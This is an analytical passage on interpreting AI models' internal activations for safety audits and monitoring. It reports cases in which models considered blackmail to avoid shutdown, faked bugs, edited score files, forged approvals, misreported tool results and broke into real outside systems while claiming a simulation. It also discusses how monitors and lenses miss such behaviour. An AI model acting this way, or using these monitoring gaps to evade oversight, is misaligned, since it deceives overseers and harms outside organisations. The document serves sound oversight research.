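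The newer model would be harder to study because it escapes less often. In 1,800 scenarios, the older model's 39% rate would give about 700 escapes, and the newer model's 3.1% rate about 56. If a probe caught 40% of those 56 escapes, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 27% to 53%, too wide to distinguish the probe from many text monitors. Researchers could train and test the monitors on the older model, but they would then have to assume that the newer model represents its intentions the same way.

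## What readings revealed in audits of frontier models

Most of the public evidence about activation readings in the most capable models comes from audits, in which a developer investigates a model before release or after something has gone wrong. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. An auditor can spend hours on one transcript and check a surprising reading with other methods, so a reading can be useful in an audit even if it is too unreliable to serve as an automatic alarm.

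### The blackmail scenario

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an AI assistant with access to email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at selected positions in the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

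| What the model has just read | Words in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the start of "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The decommissioning announcement | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| A timestamp showing that little time is left | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
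| The last token before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this sequence as the model noticing an opportunity for blackmail, recognising the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and considering coercion. This is plausible, but the readings come from the prompt alone, so they are the same in every run and can't be used to predict which runs will end in blackmail. In the experiment described below, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, so an alarm that treated "leverage" and "threatening" as signs of imminent blackmail would presumably have been wrong every time.

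The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers looked at the top 20 J-lens words across six versions of the scenario. They picked 28 words and fragments that clearly indicated an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "mock" and "evalu". They then removed the directions for these words from the residual stream at every token position in all the workspace layers, and ran each version 30 times.

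| | Unmodified model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The increase in blackmail is unlikely to be due to chance. A result of 0 in 180 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, while 13 in 180 suggests a rate between 4% and 12%. These ranges somewhat understate the uncertainty because the runs come from only six prompts.

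The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence of reduced suspicion than it looks, because J-lens directions make the model more likely to write particular words. Removing those for "scenario", "simulation" and "testing" should make it write these words less often, even if it is just as suspicious as before. The change in behaviour is more informative, since none of the 28 words is about blackmail. In the paper's examples, the model's reasoning also changed. Before the ablation, it typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". Afterwards, it treated the shutdown as real, and in a minority of runs it concluded that blackmail was its only option. Evaluation awareness was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour in this test.

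Suspicion of being tested wasn't the main reason Sonnet 4.5 refrained from blackmail, because it still didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 ablated runs. In most of these it reasoned that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. The 7% blackmail rate in the ablated runs is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in a real company. The ablation also removes directions for fragments such as "hypoth" and "experi", which the model might use for purposes unrelated to suspicion, so it may change more than whether the model suspects a test.

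A text monitor would have found the suspicion in most of the unmodified runs, since the model wrote it down 71% of the time. The J-lens was useful mainly because it let the researchers remove the suspicion and see what the model did without it.

### Unverbalised test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Auditors face a harder problem when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for this in Claude Opus 4.6, in its pre-release audit and in further experiments. In one run of a blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

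To measure how common this was, the researchers used seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description for signs of evaluation awareness. If any of the 50 showed such signs, the whole transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. Awareness in the written text was graded separately.

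More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai counted as aware. The method flagged two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

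Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but two cases in 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary coding sessions. Rare errors also add up, because a transcript counts if any of its descriptions is positive. If one description in 1,000 wrongly indicated awareness, and the errors were independent, the method would flag 4.9% of transcripts in which the model had no such awareness.

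A positive result can also mean different things on different evaluations. On the blackmail test, the grader counted descriptions that identified "a safety evaluation context". On SWE-bench Verified, it counted a description that said the text was consistent with the benchmark's format, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it counted "a complex GPQA-style question". Suspecting that someone is checking whether you misbehave matters much more for safety than recognising where a question comes from. The verbaliser may also recognise a well-known benchmark on its own, from fragments of text that it recovers from the activation.

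Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect this belief. They first computed a steering direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the share of transcripts that counted as aware and subtracting it lowered the share, even on question sets where the model never mentioned a test. Part of the effect may not come from a change in belief, though, because steering adds a representation of testing directly to the residual stream that the verbaliser describes.

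They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The awareness rate was equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. We would expect this if the model had become less suspicious, but also if the verbaliser had been inferring "benchmark" from wording that the rewrite removed.

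These checks make it likely that the measure responds to something real. They don't show that a reading of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it found awareness less often than reading the model's text did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. The descriptions didn't mention the model's suspicion even right next to the words in which the model stated it. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a low reading as evidence that the model suspects nothing.

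### Findings that other methods confirmed

The best-supported finding from the Opus 4.6 audit concerned early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model answered in Russian, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and almost never named any other foreign language.

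The readings suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Because the training data exist independently of the activations, these examples support the hypothesis much more strongly than a second reading of the same activations would have.

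In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's answer. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature affects an output, supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

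The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user. The attribution graph confirms where the number came from, but it doesn't test this conclusion about intent.

Anthropic found a more troubling case when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script setting "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions read from its residual stream referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its text. A careful text monitor could have caught the cheating, because the false statement is visible in the script, but the descriptions added a probable motive.

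### Four J-lens cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

Gurnee and colleagues describe four more cases from the same audit, this time with J-lens readings at particular tokens. In the first, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. In the second, it had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. In the third, it silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value. In the fourth, it had a subagent (a second AI agent working under it) approve an action and presented the approval as if a person had given it.

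| Case | Reading | Token | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | "panic" | A comma where the model changes course | As it turns to fabrication |
| Invented bug | "fake" | The verb "add" | Before any word related to deception in its text |
| Edited score file | "realistic" | Function words in the sentence where it decides on the edit | At the decision |
| Edited score file | "manipulation" | Part of a field name | While it types the false values |
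| Silent override | "hiding" | The start of the tool call | Before the wrong output arrives |
| Silent override | "secret" | Just after the wrong output | Before it reports a different value |
| Self-issued approval | "fake", "fraud" | The message that presents the approval | While it writes the message |
| Self-issued approval | "unsafe" | The action itself | As it acts |

Several readings appeared at or before the act, which would matter for a monitor that had to stop it. But the lead was sometimes short. In the bug case, the model's text then went back and forth between the fabrication and one more honest attempt, and "fake" appeared in the readout throughout. A text monitor reading this passage would probably have raised an alarm too, a little later.

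In the third case, the "hiding" reading appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so the model had no discrepancy to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Without that explanation, an auditor who knew how the episode ended might have taken "hiding" as evidence of a plan.

"Secret" appeared after the wrong output but before the model's answer. In the arithmetic case above, which seems to be the same kind of test, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer. The two methods may therefore give different results for when a model starts to represent concealment, or "secret" may also reflect the instructions about privacy.

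The word "fake" refers to something different in almost every case. It describes the situation in the blackmail scenario, the model's own invention in the bug case, and the approval in the last case. It also appeared in an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, where the auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which referred to the search results. The model then left the results out of its answer and made up some progress in interpretability instead. An alarm based on "fake" would have flagged all four transcripts, but someone would have had to read them to find out whether the model was deceiving anyone or had noticed an attempt to deceive it.

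### The unauthorised actions of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

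Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic relied on such statements when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should have been more careful about inferring a model's beliefs from what the model says it believes. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to look for beliefs that the model had not stated.

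The template lens showed a small difference. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the reasoning called it simulated, although nothing in the nearby text suggested that it was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the description referred to a real one that had loaded.

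The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same descriptions would appear in an environment that really was simulated. "Real" might sometimes mean only that a page had loaded or that a wallet contained money. It might also be the verbaliser's own conclusion. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as such evidence for about 1% of actions. A verbaliser also has access to little of the surrounding transcript, so it could judge the evidence as the separate copies did, even if the model in the incident believed what it wrote.

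Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether it was causing harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that denied harm and called the environment simulated, the descriptions consistently indicated rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be harmless, because the model really was writing an argument that the environment was simulated and the descriptions may only summarise that text. It concludes that the activation evidence about Mythos 5 is inconclusive on its own but weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

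The behavioural experiments are more convincing. Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, and added evidence that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. When a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped using the original route to upload the package, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. These results show that the model would act despite considerable evidence that it might do harm, whatever it believed in the original run.

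The readings were even less decisive for an internal research model that had broken into an outside system. Anthropic found a consistent sign of rationalisation at only one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. In 225 of 300 answers to follow-up questions, the model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target, but in 210 of those it continued with its task. The autoencoder indicated rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model stopped. If those were the other 15 answers, we would expect fewer than one positive at the same rate, so finding none tells us little.

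For the other two incidents, Anthropic relied on the models' text and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 openly wrote that its target was a real website but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. The problem was that the model didn't check whether it had permission, and there was no hidden belief to look for.

### Whether activation monitoring would have helped

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One, a text monitor, uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

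An activation monitor seems useful here, since a misleading argument in the text wouldn't necessarily mislead a probe. But a simpler solution is to run the text monitor twice, with and without the reasoning. With the reasoning, it would have flagged the Opus 4.7 incident and the research model's, though it would have caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Without the reasoning, it would have flagged Mythos 5. Anthropic used the autoencoder and the template lens only to interpret these transcripts, so we don't know whether, as alarms, they would have detected anything that both text monitors would miss.

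Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, which apparently include activation probes, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts. They flagged many turns from before the models reached the public internet, because the classifiers detect hacking, which was the assigned task. Anthropic therefore leaves them off in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's published plans give activation readings a larger role in investigations than in continuous monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) names interpretability as one way to find out what the models had known. For monitoring, it describes automated reviews of transcripts and a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs, but it doesn't say that either reads activations. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor a model's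 reasoning, actions and network activity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check for unverbalised evaluation awareness in future pre-release audits. Anthropic considers autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, but is working to reduce the compute they need. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-lens, which needs much less compute, could flag transcripts for review at scale, but they do not claim it would be sufficient.

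### How much the case studies can establish

In most of these cases, the investigators knew what the model had done before they interpreted the readings, and they had many words to choose from. Reading ten words from each of 25 layers at every token of a 3,000-token transcript gives 750,000 entries, many of them repeats. Looking only at tokens near a decision reduces the number, but an investigator who knows that the model fabricated a bug will still notice "panic" and may overlook a word that doesn't fit. If the model had gone on to find a real bug, "panic" might have seemed unimportant.

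Gurnee and colleagues partly answer this with tests on model organisms. In one, they fixed a list of deception-related words and counted them on 40 ordinary coding prompts. The words were common in models that had been trained on reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task) and almost absent from a clean baseline. Anthropic has also tested autoencoders by having an AI agent look for a model organism's hidden motive without knowing the answer or seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the readings help without hindsight, though the agent still usually failed.

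A case study of one transcript can't show how often the same reading appears when nothing is wrong. The claude.ai and Claude Code samples provide that baseline for evaluation awareness, and the template lens had its matched control. An auditor would need similar counts from ordinary work to interpret readings of "fake" or "manipulation" in a new transcript, particularly from sessions about security, fiction or testing, where those readings are probably common.

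Anthropic's researchers advise confirming a finding with other methods. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it puts most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, and regards agreement between the autoencoder and the template lens as meaningful evidence. Agreement makes it less likely that one tool's reading is spurious, but both tools read the same activations, so both could detect a concept that is present only because the model is discussing it. The replayed transcripts and the discovery of the faulty translations are better checks because they don't depend on readings.

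The remaining difficulty is that Anthropic developed the methods, trained the models and chose which cases to publish. Some of what it published is unflattering, including the correction of its own July account. It has also released code and autoencoders for open models, as well as the full Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use the transcript to check the behavioural analysis, but they would need the model's activations to check the readings. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, but Anthropic doesn't say in its description whether METR can take its own activation readings.

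## Reasoning that the readings miss, and how training changes them

Anthropic's audits could find only what a lens or a verbaliser can express in words. Some of a model's computation never seems to take a form these tools can read, and further training changes which parts do. An overseer needs to know whether a behaviour would normally show up in the readings before taking its absence as reassuring.

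### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The clearest evidence comes from swap experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A swap measures how much of an activation lies along the J-lens vectors of two words, then exchanges the two amounts:

```
c = V⁺ h
h_new = h + V (c_swapped − c)
```

The columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (a substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square), and c holds the amount of each vector in the activation. If the amounts are 3 and 1, the swap makes them 1 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changes its answer to 6.

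Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to find out which tasks depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never names its language and swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
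| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks. The same reading can therefore help cause the answer in one task but not in another, and the readout alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

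In the continuation experiment, the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have identified the language from the passage. An experiment on line-wrapping avoids this problem by applying the swap at every position. Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with lines of roughly equal length, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break either.

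When the researchers asked for the count, the model answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the readout at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number. The J-lens can therefore detect a character count, but the model doesn't put the count in a form the lens can read when it is only wrapping lines.

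Other methods may still detect information that the J-lens misses. In a related experiment, past-tense sentences raised the score of a tense probe by six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the probe's J-space component. The word "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking.

The J-lens also misses some steps in calculations that it mostly reveals. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings from Sonnet 4.5 include 21, 42 and 49. Yet swapping 4 or 17 for another number in the J-space had essentially no effect on the answer, so the first addition apparently happens outside it. The multiplication does use a nameable concept, "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" made the model answer 70.

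Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss these findings, at Anthropic's invitation, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He suggests that a concept needs a consistent direction if many parts of the network write it and many others read it, but that a circuit can use a private direction for what only one other circuit reads. He expects the J-lens to miss some important things and to give many false positives.

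Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent features". These are, roughly, directions along which a small change consistently grows as it passes through the network. The lens averages effects across contexts, which helps explain why consistency matters. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens can't detect it, however much it matters in each context.

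### What the model loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more generally, by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token from a band of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They tried narrower and wider bands on 14 tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on five of the tasks, even with the ablation applied to the widest band: multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. It did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on seven others: two-step questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. The ablation changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions. The predictions it changed typically depended on an unstated fact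 about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Anthropic describes the model in these experiments as interacting normally but losing its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is a fair summary, but the boundary between the abilities lost and kept is less clear than it implies. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet the ablation badly damaged performance on trivia.

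The other two tasks used the same maths problems, one with written reasoning and one without. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues think that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. If so, a text monitor and a J-lens complement each other, because a step missing from the text is more likely to appear in the readings, unless the model can do that step automatically.

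The model may still use nameable concepts in tasks it could perform after the ablation, because the procedure removed only ten vectors at each position, left some layers untouched, and couldn't remove concepts that have no single-token name. Failed swaps are also inconclusive. Swapping one country for another in questions about capitals, languages and similar facts changed the answer as expected in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping small numbers never did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from their J-lens vectors.

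The J-space holds only about six unrelated words at a time, as the lists of 80 words showed. A change of subject clears it quickly. After eight animals, a single colour displaced most of the animals from the readout. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents are best understood as one overall state of mind rather than dozens of separate items.

A calculation competes for this room more than a passive thought does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. When either the fruit or the answer was in the top ten at a token, the other was too 9% of the time, compared with 29% for readings taken from separate prompts. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the calculation to do.

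A monitor that reads only a few positions could therefore miss a concept the model is using. Even after a word drops out of the readout, the model can still use attention to retrieve the information from an earlier position.

### Whether a bad habit would leave a reading

The model is well practised at wrapping lines and does it without a nameable count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a bad habit could work the same way if training had reinforced it enough. For example, a coding model that had been rewarded many times for special-casing tests might come to do it as automatically as it breaks a line. The J-lens might then show nothing unusual, but that would not be evidence that the model was behaving well.

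The line-wrapping experiment also suggests a partial remedy, since the count appeared in the readout when the model was asked about it. An auditor could replay a suspicious transcript, ask the model what it did, and take readings as it processes the question. These might reveal information that the readings missed during the original action, but they might also reflect an explanation the model came up with only when asked.

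The trained-in faults that Gurnee and colleagues examined did show up in the readings. One model organism had learned to satisfy the biases of the systems that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's readings.

In the model trained on reward hacks, deception-related words were already common in the readings after it had trained on documents describing the hacks. They became more common after reinforcement learning taught it to use the hacks. Safety training then reduced both these words and the misbehaviour, but didn't eliminate either.

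The readings therefore rose before the model had learned the habit, so they may partly reflect the text about deception it was trained on. The model is also an easy case for the lens, because it learned about the hacks from written descriptions, which probably made it more likely to represent them in words. A habit that developed through reinforcement alone, over a much longer period, would be a harder test.

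### How far instructions change a reading

A reading is less trustworthy if the prompt can easily change it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving models text to copy or read, along with an instruction about something else. The instruction concerned a member of a category, the result of a calculation or the number of characters in a line. For the first two, they counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first in the J-lens readout at any layer and position. As noted earlier, a bare mention of the target was enough on most trials. The effect of an instruction depended on its wording:

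- **"Think about X":** the target appeared on a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models.
- **"Do not think about X":** it appeared about as often as with a bare mention.
- **"X is irrelevant to this task":** it appeared well below the rate for a bare mention in every model, but still more often than with no instruction.

The character-counting task was more sensitive to wording. With Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true count ranged from 14% to 56% across different phrasings of the instruction.

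False alarms are the more immediate problem for a monitor. They may become more common as models grow, because explicit instructions seem to affect larger models more. Instructions can also weaken a reading, so a missing reading is less informative when the model has been told in the prompt that the concept is irrelevant.

But these results don't show that a model could hide a plan. The models didn't need the target concept to copy a sentence, so they could ignore it without copying any worse. If a model needed a concept to work out what to do next, suppressing that concept would probably damage the plan too, as the ablation damaged answers to two-step questions.

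Comparing a J-lens reading with a probe could reveal when the reading comes from an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, but a probe for Python code barely moved when they excluded the J-space from it. The probe did respond to real Python code. The same pattern held for tense, parts of speech and capital letters, where the J-lens reading typically rose by several standard deviations and the probe score by at most about one. A large J-lens reading without a matching probe score may therefore mean that the model is considering an idea rather than recognising a fact. It is much less clear whether this would work for something like deceptive intent, because no text is as certain an example of deceptive intent as real Python code is of Python.

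### What post-training adds

Companies produce a base model by training a language model to predict large amounts of text. They then train it to act as an assistant, which is called post-training. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space already exists in the base model. Post-training mainly changes whose point of view it reflects.

In one prompt, the user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", readings from the post-trained model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe". Readings from the base model included words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses, although it later wrote an answer similar to the post-trained model's. In small sets of prompts about other hazards and about bereavement, the assistant's reaction also appeared in the readings while the post-trained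 model was still processing the user's message.

After post-training, the readings also include words that seem to comment on the assistant's own behaviour. When the model played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. They didn't when it answered as Claude, or in the base model. "Fictional" is also one of the words that Gurnee and colleagues use to detect evaluation awareness, so a monitor could mistake ordinary role-play for a sign that the model suspects a test.

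In another experiment, the researchers started the model's answer with an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readings, much more so than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option, and it almost never objected openly. A monitor that took "BUT" to mean that the model was about to change course would nearly always have been wrong.

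The meaning of some other words is more speculative. When the post-trained model was told not to think about a concept, it usually failed, and "damn" appeared in its readings on 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself might have produced the word.

### Training on reflections that nobody asks for

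If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to put into words, changing what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks, stopped each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

To produce the answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to write a reflection on the task. They removed the principles from the finished examples and trained Haiku 4.5 only on the text of the reflections. The training therefore included no demonstrations of good behaviour in the tasks themselves, and nobody asked the model to reflect in the later tests.

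One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a bug and now had to report on its progress. The other used 100 role-plays with a deceptive instruction hidden in the system prompt. A language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readings, so the researchers also measured the effect of ablating these words.

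| | Planted bugs | Deceptive role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, the ablation reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so the new J-space contents seem to account for most of the improvement. On the role-plays, the ablation made the original model worse too. The difference fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, which suggests these words account for about a quarter of the improvement. The rest must come from other concepts or from changes that the J-lens doesn't detect.

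The result is still striking because training on one kind of text changed both the readings and the behaviour in situations where that text never appeared. Such training may also make some readings less informative. If it makes "honest" common in the readings across many contexts, seeing the word in one of them is weaker evidence that honesty is at issue there.

### Probes after a model update

A developer that updates its model may keep using a probe trained on the old version. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a probe along (1, −0.75) gave a score of 1 to a test that wasn't in French and 0 to a French text that wasn't a test. Suppose the probe flags any score above 0.5 as a test, and an update moves the "French" direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). The activation for the French text, with "French" at strength 2, is now (1.6, 1.2). Its score is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, so the probe wrongly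 flags it as a test.

In this example, the probe still ranks every test above every other text, so its AUROC is still 100% and only the threshold is wrong. A larger change could also spoil the ranking, and then the developer would have to retrain the probe.

Small updates to a model may do limited damage to the readings, since autoencoders and activation oracles trained on one model can still read fine-tuned versions of it. Neither result measures how a probe's false-positive rate changes at a fixed threshold, which is what matters for an alarm. The differences between base and post-trained models suggest that more extensive training can change a reading considerably. Rerunning a set of labelled examples after each update is an easy precaution.

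### Readings as a training signal

A developer could reward or penalise a model according to its readings, but training against a reading can weaken the link between that reading and the model's behaviour.

The argument for training on the readings anyway is that a reward based on behaviour can't distinguish a model that behaves well on principle from one that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal the difference, but a reading might, and the J-lens takes little enough compute to apply throughout training. The swaps and ablations also show that some J-space contents affect behaviour, so changing them could correct a fault at its source. Reflection training gives this argument some support, but it trained the model only on text and didn't reward any reading.

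The main argument against training a model against its readings is that the developer would lose a way of checking its own work. A reading that played no part in training can show that the training went wrong. If the developer has trained the model to produce a reassuring reading, that reading is much weaker evidence of success. Keeping a second method for audits would help, but lenses, probes and verbalisers all read the same activations, so training against one could make the others less reliable too. The developer would have to rely more on tests of behaviour.

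Penalising a concept could also damage good behaviour that depends on it. In Claude Opus 4.5, for example, "fake" and "injection" appeared in the readings because the model recognised that search results were invented, so penalising those words might make it easier to deceive.

Another experiment shows that representing a concept can help a model avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 descriptions that implied a concept and asked it to name a different one. For example, a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name another country. Ablating the implied concept in the early part of the workspace made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked. By analogy, a model may need to represent "poison" or "fraud" to avoid it, and penalizing that representation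 could make the harmful answer more likely.

For now, the arguments against training directly on readings seem stronger, particularly for readings that a developer also relies on to detect deception. Readings can still improve training indirectly. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used them to find badly translated training examples. A developer can correct such examples without rewarding the model for any particular reading.
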